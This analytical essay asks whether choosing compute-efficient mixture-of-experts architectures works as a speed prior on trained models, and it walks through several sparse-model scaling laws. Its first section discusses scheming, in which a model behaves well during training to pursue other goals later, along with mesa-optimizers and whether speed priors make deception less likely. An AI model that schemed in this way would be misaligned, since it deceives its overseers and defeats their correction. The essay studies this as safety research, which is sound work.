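# Compute-optimal architecture choice as a speed prior on trained models

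## What a speed prior is and how choosing an architecture could act as one

Large language models are neural networks that predict text. Before training one, its developers choose an architecture, which determines the network's parts, how they connect and how much arithmetic they do. Many developers now choose mixture-of-experts architectures, also called sparse architectures, which store many alternative blocks of parameters and run only a few of them on each piece of text. They do this mainly because, for the same amount of computation, a sparse network usually reaches a lower loss (a smaller error in predicting text) than a dense network, which uses all its parameters every time. An architecture is compute-optimal if it gives the lowest predicted loss for a fixed amount of computation.

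In the theory of prediction, a speed prior is a preference, held before seeing any data, for programs that take little computation to run. Writers on AI safety have borrowed the idea because a preference for fast programs could lead training towards different internal algorithms, and possibly different goals, than a preference for short ones. Developers who pick architectures because they use less computation may be applying a speed prior unintentionally. Whether they are depends first on what training can change in a network.

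### How a transformer processes a token

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. A feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original size. Each step adds its output to the vector and passes the sum on. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

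The entries of these matrices are the network's parameters, or weights, which start out random. During training, the developers run the network on text and compare its predictions with the token that followed. The loss is high when the network gave that token a low probability. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For large models, developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

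Training doesn't add layers, widen matrices or reorder the steps. Nordic Semiconductor's *Traditional approaches to building neural networks*, a guide for engineers who put small networks on chips, notes that the structure stays fixed while training optimizes the parameters, and that networks often end up larger than necessary as a result. Multiplying by a matrix takes the same amount of computation whatever numbers it contains, so a dense network uses as much computation per token on the last day of training as on the first. A common rule of thumb for this amount is two FLOPs (floating-point operations, here one multiplication and one addition) per parameter per token, plus computation for attention that grows with the length of the text.

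A sparse layer replaces the single feed-forward block with many, called experts, and adds a small component called the router. The router multiplies the token's vector by its own matrix to get one score per expert. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores, a method called top-k routing, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores.

Suppose the vector has 4,096 entries and each expert expands it to 16,384. Each expert then has about 134 million parameters, and a layer with 64 experts has about 8.6 billion total parameters. With k = 2, each token uses about 268 million of these. They are called the active parameters, and their number largely determines the computation per token. The router adds only about 262,000 parameters. A dense block with 8.6 billion parameters would need 32 times as much computation per token. The layer's sparsity, the share of experts that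 a token doesn't use, is 1 − 2/64, or about 97%.

Gradient descent trains the router together with the experts, so training influences which experts process each token. The developers set k, so training doesn't change how much computation each token gets.

### The simplicity prior and the speed prior

A prior is a set of weights that a learner gives to hypotheses before seeing data. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over every computable hypothesis. It weights each program for a universal computer by the probability of generating that program with coin flips, which is 2⁻ˡ for a program of l bits. The prior probability of some data is the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce it. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, regardless of how long the program takes to run, so short programs dominate, which is why this is called a simplicity prior.

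In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber proposed an alternative that takes running time into account. He postulated that the total prior probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), he motivated this by pointing out that Solomonoff's prior assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. In *The New AI* (2003), he added that if a machine generated the data, it probably had limited resources, so data that take a lot of computation should be rarer.

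He defined the speed prior through a random procedure called GUESS. GUESS tosses a coin until it lands heads and sets a time limit of 2ⁱ steps, where i is the number of tosses. It then starts running a program. Each time the computer needs the next bit of the program, GUESS tosses the coin to supply it and halves the time limit. It stops when the steps taken exceed the limit. The speed prior of some data is the probability that the output of GUESS begins with those data. Doubling the computation time of an outcome halves its probability.

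Length still counts in this procedure, and counts twice, because each bit needs the right coin toss and also halves the remaining time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that a program of l bits that takes t steps contributes 2⁻²ˡ/t to Schmidhuber's prior, up to a constant factor. The paper also proposes a variant with weight 2⁻ˡ/t, which counts length once. It proves that a predictor using this variant does almost as well as Solomonoff's, with error bounds only a logarithmic factor worse, as long as the source of the data can be estimated in polynomial time. So a learner with a speed prior can still learn a great deal, but the prior changes which of several adequate programs gets most of the weight.

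In a toy example with invented numbers, the priors favor different programs. The task is to answer 16 yes-or-no questions whose answers follow a rule that is easy to state but slow to compute. One program states the rule in 10 bits and takes 2²⁰ (about a million) steps. The other is a lookup table that takes 8 steps but needs 24 bits, 16 for the answers and 8 for the code that fetches them.

| Weight of a program | Short slow program (10 bits, 2²⁰ steps) | Lookup table (24 bits, 2³ steps) | Which gets more weight |
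|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻ˡ (simplicity prior) | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻²⁴ | Short program, by 16,384 to 1 |
| 2⁻ˡ/t (2016 variant) | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻²⁷ | Lookup table, by 8 to 1 |
| 2⁻²ˡ/t (Schmidhuber's speed prior) | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁵¹ | Short program, by 2,048 to 1 |

The two speed priors also differ in how they trade program length against running time. Under the 2016 variant, the table gets more weight than the short, slow program if it cuts running time by more than a factor of two for each extra bit of length. Under Schmidhuber's version, it has to cut running time by more than a factor of four per bit. If the slow program took 2⁴⁰ steps, the table would get more weight under both. Which program gets more weight matters for new inputs, because both answer the 16 known questions correctly but only the short one can answer a seventeenth.

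A sparse layer somewhat resembles the lookup table, but only in its use of memory and compute. It stores many parameters and uses few of them on any one input. A network with room for a large table may still learn a compact rule.

*Musings on the Speed Prior*, a post from the AI safety literature, treats the speed prior as a family of priors that measure speed differently. Some measure a program as a circuit, by its number of gates or its depth (the longest path from input to output). Others count a Turing machine's steps, taking either the maximum over all inputs or the average over typical ones. An architecture can therefore be faster on one measure but not on another. For example, top-k routing reduces the number of operations per token but does not by itself shorten the path through the layers.

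### The objection from fixed runtime

The most direct case against applying any of this to neural networks came from a debate about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argued against the idea that training will probably produce schemers because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. They pointed out that, by the same reasoning, networks should memorize their training data and fail on anything new, since far more functions do that than generalize, yet networks do generalize. In the comments on the post, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that their version of the argument misused the mathematics, and he used priors over programs to explain where.

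Nora Belrose answered that Solomonoff's prior, speed priors and priors over circuits have nothing to do with deep learning, because gradient descent searches over the "parameters of an arithmetic circuit of fixed structure, size, and runtime", not over programs of different lengths. Hubinger said it was trivially easy to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and Belrose asked him for an example.

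Belrose is right on the narrow point that if every setting of the weights takes the same compute to run, gradient descent has no faster setting to find, and a prior that ranks hypotheses by compute can't distinguish between them. One can object that the algorithm a network has learned differs from the circuit that runs it. A network with sixty layers may compute its answer in the first ten and pass it unchanged through the rest. A commenter on *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* pointed to research suggesting that gradient descent already favours solutions of minimal depth. *Deep learning as program synthesis* goes further and proposes that deep learning works because it searches for simple, compositional algorithms that explain the data. If so, the programs inside a fixed circuit vary in both depth and length. But any preference among them would come from gradient descent, and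 the hardware would still perform every multiplication whichever program the network learned.

We can also reply to Belrose without disputing that the runtime is fixed. Developers chose the runtime, along with the structure and size, before gradient descent began. When they chose a sparse architecture, they generally did so because it needed little compute for the loss it reached.

### Budgets, penalties and selection

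Machine-learning engineers call the two processes the inner loop and the outer loop. *The Outer Loop*, an industry article from the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, describes the inner loop as training, in which a model makes predictions, compares them with the truth and updates its weights. The outer loop is the set of decisions around training, such as the architecture, the learning rate and the data. Computation can constrain a learned algorithm in either loop, and the constraint can take quite different forms.

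A hard budget, such as Belrose's fixed circuit, is a cutoff. An architecture with a given number of layers and active parameters cannot run an algorithm that needs more computation per token than it provides, but algorithms that fit are not penalized for using more of the budget. In the toy case, a budget of 1,000 steps rules out the short program however short it is. A budget of two million steps admits both programs, and the choice between them then depends on simplicity or some other bias. The cutoff matters a lot if good algorithms only just fit, and very little if there is plenty of room.

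A penalty grows with the amount of computation used. Adaptive computation time, a design for recurrent networks, lets the network learn how many steps to take on each input and adds a penalty to the loss for each step. This pushes gradient descent toward faster solutions, so it acts as a speed prior in roughly the usual sense. Ordinary transformer training has no such term. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering are a partial exception. Training can change how many tokens they write, so a penalty on long outputs is a penalty on time, though the computation per token stays fixed.

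Developers choose among budgets only in the outer loop. They train networks under several architectures, each with its own hard budget, compare the losses, and build the large model on the one that reaches the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. Let P(a) be the probability that developers adopt architecture a, and P(f | a) the probability that training within a produces algorithm f. The overall probability of getting f is the sum of P(a) × P(f | a) over all architectures. Gradient descent controls only P(f | a). If P(a) is lower for architectures that take more computation to run, then algorithms that arise mainly in those architectures become less likely overall, even though no training run penalizes time.

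Schmidhuber's prior has the same form. GUESS draws a time limit, then runs a program within it. Finishing early doesn't make a program more probable. The preference for speed comes entirely from longer limits being less likely. So the whole process can have a speed prior even if the runtime is fixed within each run. Schmidhuber was writing about programs on a Turing machine, so the parallel with architecture choice is an inference from the definitions.

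The parallel is loose in several ways. Developers want low loss for a given budget, and when they have more money they often buy a larger model that uses more computation per token, whereas GUESS makes large time limits rare no matter what they would achieve. The outer loop therefore favors more prediction per unit of computation, which need not mean less computation. Developers also choose among a handful of designs, which is much coarser than assigning a weight to every program. They choose after seeing results from smaller runs, so their preference is "prior" only relative to the large training run that follows.

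### The three links

For architecture choice to act as a speed prior that matters to AI safety, three things have to be true:

1. Developers select architectures for cheap computation.
2. The architecture they select changes which algorithms the network learns.
3. That change affects the network's goals, or whether it has goals at all.

Developers plausibly favor architectures that need less compute, and we can test this against scaling laws and the published designs of large models. *Network Architectures*, a textbook chapter, treats the amount of computation as part of what an architecture is, and describes the architecture as what the hardware must do. But a developer can care about compute and still pick a design for other reasons, such as how much memory it needs or how well it runs on the available chips.

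The effect on learned algorithms is less certain. A sparse network and a dense one with the same loss might have learned much the same algorithms, with the sparse one using less compute. Or the sparse network might rely more on stored facts and less on general procedures, as the comparison with a lookup table would suggest. Experiments can distinguish these possibilities, at least in small models.

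The step to goals is the weakest, and most of what exists on it is hypothesis. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself runs a search for ways to achieve some objective. Its hypothesis is that details of architecture will significantly affect whether such models arise. It also includes an argument that a penalty on running time should favour precomputed rules of thumb over search, because a model that searches as it runs is doing work that training could have done in advance. A penalty on description length should do the opposite, because a search procedure can be short. On this view, a speed prior would make goal-directed search less likely. Whether it would count against deception in particular is a separate question.

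*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* itself reasons from architecture to goals at one point. One reason it gives for doubting that networks will scheme is that modern deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, while scheming seems to need chains of if-then reasoning that a shallow network would struggle to carry out. This argument requires only that the circuit's form, which the developers chose, limits what the circuit can learn. It does not require gradient descent to search over runtimes.

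No author appears to have stated all three links together as a claim about what developers already do. *Risks from Learned Optimization* comes close in discussing the effects of architecture and time penalties, but it attributes the bias towards fast algorithms to the training process. *Deception I ain't got time for that*, by Paul Colognese, likewise defines a speed prior as a property of a training process that favours fast programs. One of Colognese's proposals does use the outer loop. It treats model size as a stand-in for speed, starts with a small network, and enlarges it until it performs well enough. He offered this as a possible safety measure, whereas commercial developers who look for the lowest loss per FLOP follow a different rule for different reasons. The wording closest to the general claim is on an unsigned reference site, Bayesian Statistics, which lists architecture search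 beside gradient descent and early stopping as a source of bias towards computationally efficient hypotheses, and adds that models needing excessive computation are in effect discarded. The passage is about generalization and does not mention goals.

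## The 2022 scaling law for routed models and the price it puts on computation

A developer who wants to choose an architecture by its cost can use scaling laws to predict how well each design will do before paying for the full training run. Researchers train many small models, fit a formula to their losses, and use it to estimate the losses of larger ones. The established formulas were for dense models and used a single model size, but a sparse model has both a total and an active parameter count. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas et al., 2022) measured how the loss depends on both. From its formula we can work out how much computation a developer saves by storing more parameters.

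### The experiment

The group, most of whom worked at DeepMind, trained 168 transformers. They started from dense models of six sizes, between 15 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For each size they built sparse versions by replacing every second feed-forward block with a set of experts, each as large as the block it replaced. The number of experts ranged from 2 to 512 in powers of two, and each token went to one expert per sparse layer. The sparse versions of the 1.3-billion-parameter model therefore still used about 1.3 billion parameters per token, although the largest stored about 200 billion. In the paper, N is the number of active parameters and E is the number of experts.

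Every model in this sweep trained on 130 billion tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates that training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter per token. Models with the same N therefore took almost the same compute to train, however many experts they had. If the loss fell as E rose at fixed N, the extra stored parameters were the cause.

The fixed number of tokens also limits what we can learn from the results about larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that developers should double the training tokens whenever they double the model size. In Clark's sweep, the smallest models were trained on more than 8,000 tokens per active parameter and the largest on 100.

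The group repeated the sweep with three routing methods, because a router's choice of expert is all-or-nothing and gradient descent can't adjust it directly:

- S-BASE multiplies each expert's output by the router's probability for that expert, which gives gradient descent something to adjust. It also reassigns tokens so that all experts get roughly equal shares.
- RL-R trains the router by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the network gives the correct next token a higher probability.
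- HASH has no trained router. It divides the token's number in the vocabulary by E and uses the remainder to pick the expert, so the same token always goes to the same expert, whatever the context.

All three routing methods lowered the loss at every model size. S-BASE did best, but HASH came close. In the fits for the 1.3-billion-parameter models, doubling the number of experts lowered the loss by about 1.3% with S-BASE and 1.0% with HASH. So a large part of the gain came from having more parameters to look up, even when a fixed rule chose which ones to use. This fits the comparison between a sparse layer and a lookup table, though each HASH expert still computes on a vector that contains information about the context.

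### How the law is built

For dense models, Clark and colleagues used the power law that earlier work had found:

log L = a log N + d

L is the loss, and all logarithms here are base 10. The 2022 estimate of a is −0.078, close to the −0.076 of the 2020 work. At this value, a model with ten times the parameters has about 16% lower loss.

The simplest way to include experts is to give them a power law of their own:

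log L = a log N + b log E + d

Doubling the experts cut the loss by a smaller percentage in large models than in small ones, whereas the formula with a single b implies the same percentage at every size. When the group fitted b separately at each size, the S-BASE value went from −0.035 at 15 million parameters to −0.019 at 1.3 billion, so doubling the experts cut the loss by 2.4% in the smallest models and 1.3% in the largest. The formula with a single b missed some losses by more than 0.2, mostly by predicting too low a loss for large models with many experts.

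They therefore added a term in which size and experts interact:

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

The benefit of experts now depends on b + c log N. Since b is negative and c is positive, this sum moves toward zero as N grows, and each extra expert helps less. The new term cut the error on held-out models by about a quarter for S-BASE.

Their last change was to let the benefit of experts level off. They replaced E with an adjusted number Ê:

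1/Ê = 1/(E − 1 + (1/E_start − 1/E_max)⁻¹) + 1/E_max

For a dense model, with E = 1, Ê equals E_start. As E grows without limit, Ê approaches E_max. Under the S-BASE fit, Ê is about 91 for 128 experts and about 195 for 512, and it never exceeds 314. Replacing E with Ê reduced the held-out error only slightly, from 0.0060 to 0.0058, but Clark and colleagues kept the change because it affects what the law predicts for very large models.

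### The effective parameter count

The law also gives the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss as a given sparse one. Clark and colleagues call this the effective parameter count. To find it, we set the predicted loss of a dense model with N̄ parameters equal to that of the sparse model and solve for N̄:

log N̄ = [(a + c log Ê) log N + b (log Ê − log E_start)] / (a + c log E_start)

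The S-BASE coefficients are a = −0.082, b = −0.108, c = 0.009, E_start = 1.847 and E_max = 314.478. For 128 experts, log Ê is 1.961 and log E_start is 0.266. Putting these in gives

log N̄ = 0.8084 log N + 2.299

For a model with 5 million active parameters, log N is 6.699 and log N̄ is 7.715, or about 52 million parameters. The paper gives 55 million for the same example. With either figure, the sparse model matches a dense one that uses at least ten times as much computation per token. The example is a slight extrapolation, since the smallest models in the sweep had 15 million active parameters.

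With 1 billion active parameters, log N is 9 and log N̄ is 9.575, so N̄ is about 3.8 billion. The same 128 experts now save a factor of less than four. Adding more would not help much, because even an unlimited number would raise the effective count only to about 5.7 billion. The gain from 128 experts is still far larger than the noise between runs. The law predicts a loss of 2.28 for the dense model and 2.06 with 128 experts, whereas test runs that differed only in their random seed were within 0.01 of each other.

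The effective count also depends on the text used to measure it. A model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts matched a dense model of 370 million on the main validation data. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, it matched a dense model of 284 million. On The Pile, a collection of varied text, it matched one of 535 million. A sparse and a dense model can therefore have the same overall loss but differ in what they predict well. This is weak evidence that they have learned different algorithms, because they could also have learned the same ones to different degrees.

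### Trading storage for computation

The law in N and E applies only to one kind of sparse model. Clark and colleagues also trained models that sent each token to two or four experts, and models that made a quarter or all of the feed-forward blocks sparse. Each variant needed its own coefficients. To bring them under one formula, the group replaced N with F, the computation for one pass through the network, and E with B = P/F, where P is the number of total parameters:

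log L = a log F + b log B̂ + c log F log B̂ + d

B̂ is B with the same kind of leveling off, and the coefficients have new values. The variants now fell on nearly the same curves, apart from a small deviation when only a quarter of the blocks were sparse. So a developer can predict the loss fairly well from computation and stored parameters, without knowing the routing details.

The combinations of F and P that reach a given loss form a curve. At one end is a dense model, which stores the fewest parameters and uses all of them. Farther along the curve, models use less computation but store more parameters. The table shows some combinations that should match the loss of a dense model with 1 billion parameters. They come from solving the S-BASE law in N and E, assuming that about 30% of the dense model's parameters are in the blocks that become sparse, as in the paper's larger architectures.

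| Active parameters | Experts | FLOPs per token | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Dense | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| 500 million | 11 | 1 billion | About 2 billion |
| 250 million | 67 | 0.5 billion | About 5 billion |
| 125 million | About 590 | 0.25 billion | About 22 billion |

The first halving of computation requires about twice the storage, the next multiplies storage by another two and a half, and the last by more than four. The last row also uses slightly more than 512 experts, the most that the group tested.

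The best row depends on which resources the developer wants to minimize. If only FLOPs count, each row beats the one above it, because storage carries no penalty. If the developer minimizes FLOPs multiplied by total parameters, the 500-million-parameter model does about as well as the dense one and the other two do worse. The scaling law gives the rate at which storage can replace computation, but the developer's budget determines how much weight each gets. Research on compute-optimal models usually sets the budget in FLOPs, which penalizes computation heavily and storage hardly at all.

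Clark and colleagues compared one, two and four experts per token, and their recommendation depended on counting FLOPs. Sending each token to more experts always gave a lower loss for a given number of stored parameters, but they recommended one expert because it was always among the best choices for a given number of FLOPs. They also found that halving the number of experts per token nearly doubled the speed of training and of running the model.

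When memory is limited, developers have less reason to choose sparse models. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) extended Clark's formula to allow for different amounts of training data and calculated the best number of experts under several memory limits. For a training budget of 10²² FLOPs, the best choice was 32 or more experts with 640 gigabytes of memory, 16 with 80 gigabytes, and 4 with 24 gigabytes. For a budget of 10²⁴ FLOPs, a dense model was best with either 80 or 24 gigabytes.

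Speed priors penalize both a program's length and its running time. A developer who counts only FLOPs penalizes running time but lets length grow until extra storage stops helping. A network's total parameter count limits how long a program it can hold, so choosing from the lower rows of the table allows longer programs but less computation per token. This selection penalizes length less than a speed prior does, which leaves more room for solutions like the lookup table. It would work against deceptive models only if deception needed extra computation and not just extra storage. Clark and colleagues do not discuss priors over programs, so this interpretation is an inference from their law.

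The pressure toward less computation per token is weaker when developers start from a training budget instead of a target loss. With the number of tokens fixed, as in Clark's sweep, the budget also fixes N, so adding experts improves the model without changing its computation per token. If developers can also choose the number of tokens, they do better by training a smaller active network on more data. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated that with 10²² FLOPs, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens. With 32 experts, the best model has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens, so it uses about a third less computation per token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern at each of the five budgets it examines. As sparsity increases, the optimal number of active parameters falls, the optimal total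 rises, and the loss goes down.

Routing alone doesn't reduce the number of layers a token passes through, but switching to a smaller sparse model can. Clark's 870-million-parameter design had 16 layers, and the 130-million-parameter design had 12.

### The advice and the predicted cutoff

Clark and colleagues recommended sparse layers for any model with up to 1.3 billion active parameters, the largest size in their sweep. They suggested using S-BASE by default, with 64 or 128 experts, and making at least half of the feed-forward blocks sparse. Adding more experts would still lower the loss, but by less and less. In the slides for their conference talk on *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, they warned that fast software for sparse models was surprisingly hard to build and that the best approach depended heavily on the hardware.

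"Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models" also predicted a size above which sparse layers would stop helping. This cutoff is where b + c log N reaches zero, at log N = −b/c. The rounded S-BASE coefficients give log N = 12, or 1 trillion active parameters, and the paper's more precise figure is 937 billion. The cutoff is 85 billion for RL-R and 83 billion for HASH. Because Ê levels off, the law also implies that no sparse model below the cutoff can match a dense model above it, however many experts it has. If this prediction had held, developers choosing architectures by their computation would have returned to dense models at the largest scales, where they would no longer have had a reason to store more and compute less.

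The prediction was always uncertain, because the S-BASE cutoff is about 700 times the size of the largest model in the sweep and is very sensitive to the coefficients. With b held at −0.108, values of c that round to 0.009 put the cutoff anywhere from about 230 billion to 5 trillion parameters. The group also used RL-R to train a larger model with about 7 billion active parameters and 64 experts. After 100 billion tokens, this model clearly beat a dense model of the same size, although its training settings differed from those in the sweep.

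Clark and colleagues expected the cutoff to rise with more training data and wrote in the slides that it "isn't some fundamental limitation of routing". Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues rejected the cutoff in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) because it depended on fixing both the length of training and the size of the experts.

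## The scaling law for fine-grained experts and the laws that followed

Clark and colleagues made every expert as large as the feed-forward block it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues varied the expert size and asked how small experts should be, and how long to train, when training compute is the only limit. Their law predicts that sparse models outperform dense ones at every scale. If it is right, developers who choose architectures for compute efficiency have no reason to return to dense designs.

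### Granularity

Granularity, G, is the width to which a standard feed-forward block expands a token's vector, divided by the width to which one expert expands it. If the standard block expands each vector to 16,384 entries, an expert with G = 8 expands it to 2,048. Compared with a layer at G = 1, the layer holds eight times as many experts and sends each token to eight times as many, so the total and active parameters stay the same, apart from those in the router.

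The number of experts in a layer is E × G, where the expansion rate E is the ratio of the sparse layer's parameters to the standard block's. When G = 1, E is the number of experts, as in Clark's law. Krajewski and colleagues set E to 64 in their main experiments, following Clark's recommendation.

Finer experts give the router more combinations to choose from. With 64 full-sized experts and one per token, it has 64 options. With G = 2 it picks two experts out of 128, which makes 8,128 possible pairs, and with G = 8 there are about 10¹⁷ possible sets. Krajewski and colleagues expected this flexibility to lower the loss, but in principle it could also make a network generalize worse. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) derives a worst-case bound on the error on new data, and one term in the bound grows with the number of possible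 routing patterns. If E is fixed, that term grows in proportion to G. The bound is loose, because a trained router may use only a small fraction of the possible patterns.

### The fitted law

The group trained over 100 models on 16 to 130 billion tokens, with G between 1 and 16. The sparse models had 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, but only about 3 to 85 million active ones. The dense comparison models covered the same range of active parameters.

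In these sparse models, each expert selected the same number of tokens from a group of 256. Some tokens could therefore get more experts than others, whereas top-k routing gives each token a fixed number. Training could move computation from one token to another, but it couldn't change the total.

For sparse models, the fitted law is

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the total number of parameters, unlike in Clark's law, and D is the number of training tokens. The dense law has the same form without the granularity term.

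| Coefficient | Sparse (E = 64) | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| a | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| α | 0.115 | 0.126 |
| g | 2.1 | – |
| γ | 0.58 | – |
| b | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| β | 0.147 | 0.127 |
| c | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Krajewski and colleagues kept it the same for every architecture because it represents randomness in the text. They left G out of the data term because extra tokens reduced the loss by almost the same amount at every granularity. They kept a in the size term because, without it, a small model with infinitely fine experts would reach a loss of c given enough data.

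The typical error of the fit was 0.015. It rose to 0.019 when the 20% of models with the lowest loss were held out and predicted from the rest.

We can use the law to calculate how much an increase in granularity is worth in model size. At G = 1, the numerator of the size term is 2.1 + 18.1 = 20.2. At G = 32, G^0.58 is about 7.46, so the numerator is 2.1/7.46 + 18.1 = 18.38. This makes the size term smaller by a factor of 20.2/18.38, or 1.099. To get the same reduction from a larger model, N^0.115 would have to increase by a factor of 1.099, and N by a factor of 1.099^(1/0.115), or about 2.27.

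With E fixed, active parameters grow in proportion to total parameters, so a model with G = 32 matches a G = 1 model that does about 2.3 times as much computation per token, ignoring the router. Most of this gain is reached by G = 8, where the factor is 1.9, and infinitely fine experts would raise it to only 2.6. The gain also depends on the expansion rate. Krajewski and colleagues ran a smaller set of experiments with E = 16, and the coefficients from those experiments give a factor of only about 1.6 for G = 32.

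### The cost of the router

The router scores every expert for every token, so its work grows with the number of experts. Krajewski and colleagues included this in the training compute:

F = (12 × d² × 6 + d × E × G × 14) × D × (number of layers)

Here d is the length of a token's vector. The first term covers attention and the active experts, at 6 FLOPs per parameter. The second covers the router, where the group estimated 14 FLOPs per parameter because tokens also have to be moved to their experts and back. With E = 64, the ratio of the second term to the first is about 12.4 × G/d. At a granularity of 16, the router therefore adds 78% to the computation of the rest of the network in their narrowest models, where d = 256, and about 5% when d = 4,096.

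The group then searched for the N, D and G that minimize predicted loss for each budget, assuming that d is 64 times the number of layers. The last column below comes from applying the formula for F to their results.

| Active parameters | Tokens | Best G | Training FLOPs | Predicted loss | Computation added by router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.37 billion | 8 | 2.95 × 10¹⁸ | 3.133 | 12% |
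| 1 billion | 28.9 billion | 16 | 1.93 × 10²⁰ | 2.491 | 11% |
| 3 billion | 72.9 billion | 16 | 1.41 × 10²¹ | 2.245 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 138 billion | 32 | 6.46 × 10²¹ | 2.076 | 12% |
| 70 billion | 941 billion | 32 | 4.16 × 10²³ | 1.694 | 6% |
| 300 billion | 2.96 trillion | 64 | 5.69 × 10²⁴ | 1.503 | 7% |
| 1 trillion | 7.94 trillion | 64 | 4.97 × 10²⁵ | 1.367 | 5% |

The best granularity rises with the compute budget because larger models have longer vectors, so the router takes up a smaller share of the computation. Going from G = 16 to G = 32 helps about as much as adding 7% more parameters, whatever the model's size. In the model with 1 billion active parameters, the change would add 11% to the computation, which outweighs the benefit. With 7 billion, it adds only 6%, so the best G rises to 32.

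The group saw the same trade-off in a real training run. In a model with 7 million active parameters, G = 8 gave a lower loss than G = 16 after the same training time, because the router's overhead at G = 16 outweighed the gain from finer-grained experts.

### How far the predictions extrapolate

Krajewski and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal sparse model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs matches a dense one trained with 20 times as much compute, and that above 10²⁵ FLOPs the dense model would need more than 40 times as much. Both figures are extrapolations, since their largest training run used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The first budget is 5 times that amount and the second is 500,000 times.

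Every row of the table is also an extrapolation. Even the smallest model in the table has more active parameters than any model trained in the experiments, and no experiment used to fit the law had a granularity above 16. Resampling the data gave a fairly stable best granularity, but the best number of tokens for the largest model ranged from 5.3 to 16.9 trillion.

The published coefficients are rounded but precise enough for a rough check. They give a saving of about 22 times at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and about 34 times at 5 × 10²⁵. These results support the first claim and the trend, but the second figure is less certain. Loss falls so slowly at these scales that an error of 0.015 in the loss would change the estimated saving at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs by more than a quarter.

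*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a law for the computational advantage of sparse models over dense ones. It predicted a factor of just over 7 at 10²² FLOPs, with 3.1% of the experts active and a granularity of 12. This is much lower than the factor of about 25 that Krajewski's coefficients give at a similar budget.

### Why Krajewski and colleagues reject the cutoff

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the predicted cutoff to Clark training every model in the sweep on 130 billion tokens. They argue that sparse models need longer training to become competitive but then improve faster. If model size keeps growing without more tokens, both sparse and dense models eventually become badly undertrained, and dense models perform better. Adding tokens as models grow avoids this. When each model has its best combination of size, training length and granularity, the predicted advantage of sparse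 models grows with scale.

The prediction follows from their law, but the explanation doesn't fit their coefficients very well. The data term is larger for sparse models only below about 1,300 tokens. At 130 billion tokens, it is 0.72 for sparse models and 1.04 for dense ones. This difference outweighs any advantage in the size term for a dense model with the same number of active parameters. So their law predicts no cutoff even when the number of tokens is fixed at Clark's value.

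The difference in token counts therefore doesn't fully explain why the two laws extrapolate differently. Krajewski's sparse models improve more slowly with size than the dense ones, with an α of 0.115 against 0.126, which is consistent with Clark's finding that experts help large models less. But the largest had 85 million active parameters, about a fifteenth of the largest in Clark's sweep, so Krajewski's law isn't a direct test of what happens near a trillion parameters.

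Later work supports them on the main point. *Towards Greater Leverage* found that the advantage of sparse models over dense ones grows with the training budget. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that sparsity lowered the loss at about the same rate at every budget tested. Neither paper found signs that dense models become the better choice at larger budgets.

### Sparsity as a free variable

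Krajewski and colleagues deliberately left the expansion rate out of their law. Larger values of E usually lower the loss but take more memory, so a budget in FLOPs alone couldn't tell a developer where to stop. Abnar and colleagues, at Apple, studied this trade-off directly. They varied the share of unused experts, S, along with model size at several fixed training budgets, and proposed this law:

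L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

N is again the total number of parameters, and the coefficients are separate from Krajewski's. The fourth term lets the effect of sparsity depend on model size.

With no limit on total parameters, the loss kept falling as sparsity rose, and the best models again had fewer active parameters. With total parameters fixed, making the model sparser reduces the computation per token without adding parameters, and the best level of sparsity was often below 100%. That level rose with total parameters and approached 100% in large models. For a given model size, it fell as the training budget grew.

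A developer who counts only FLOPs would therefore choose the sparsest model available. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Amazon researchers fitted a scaling law to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. At a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the law predicts an optimal sparsity of 98.5%, the highest level their data supported.

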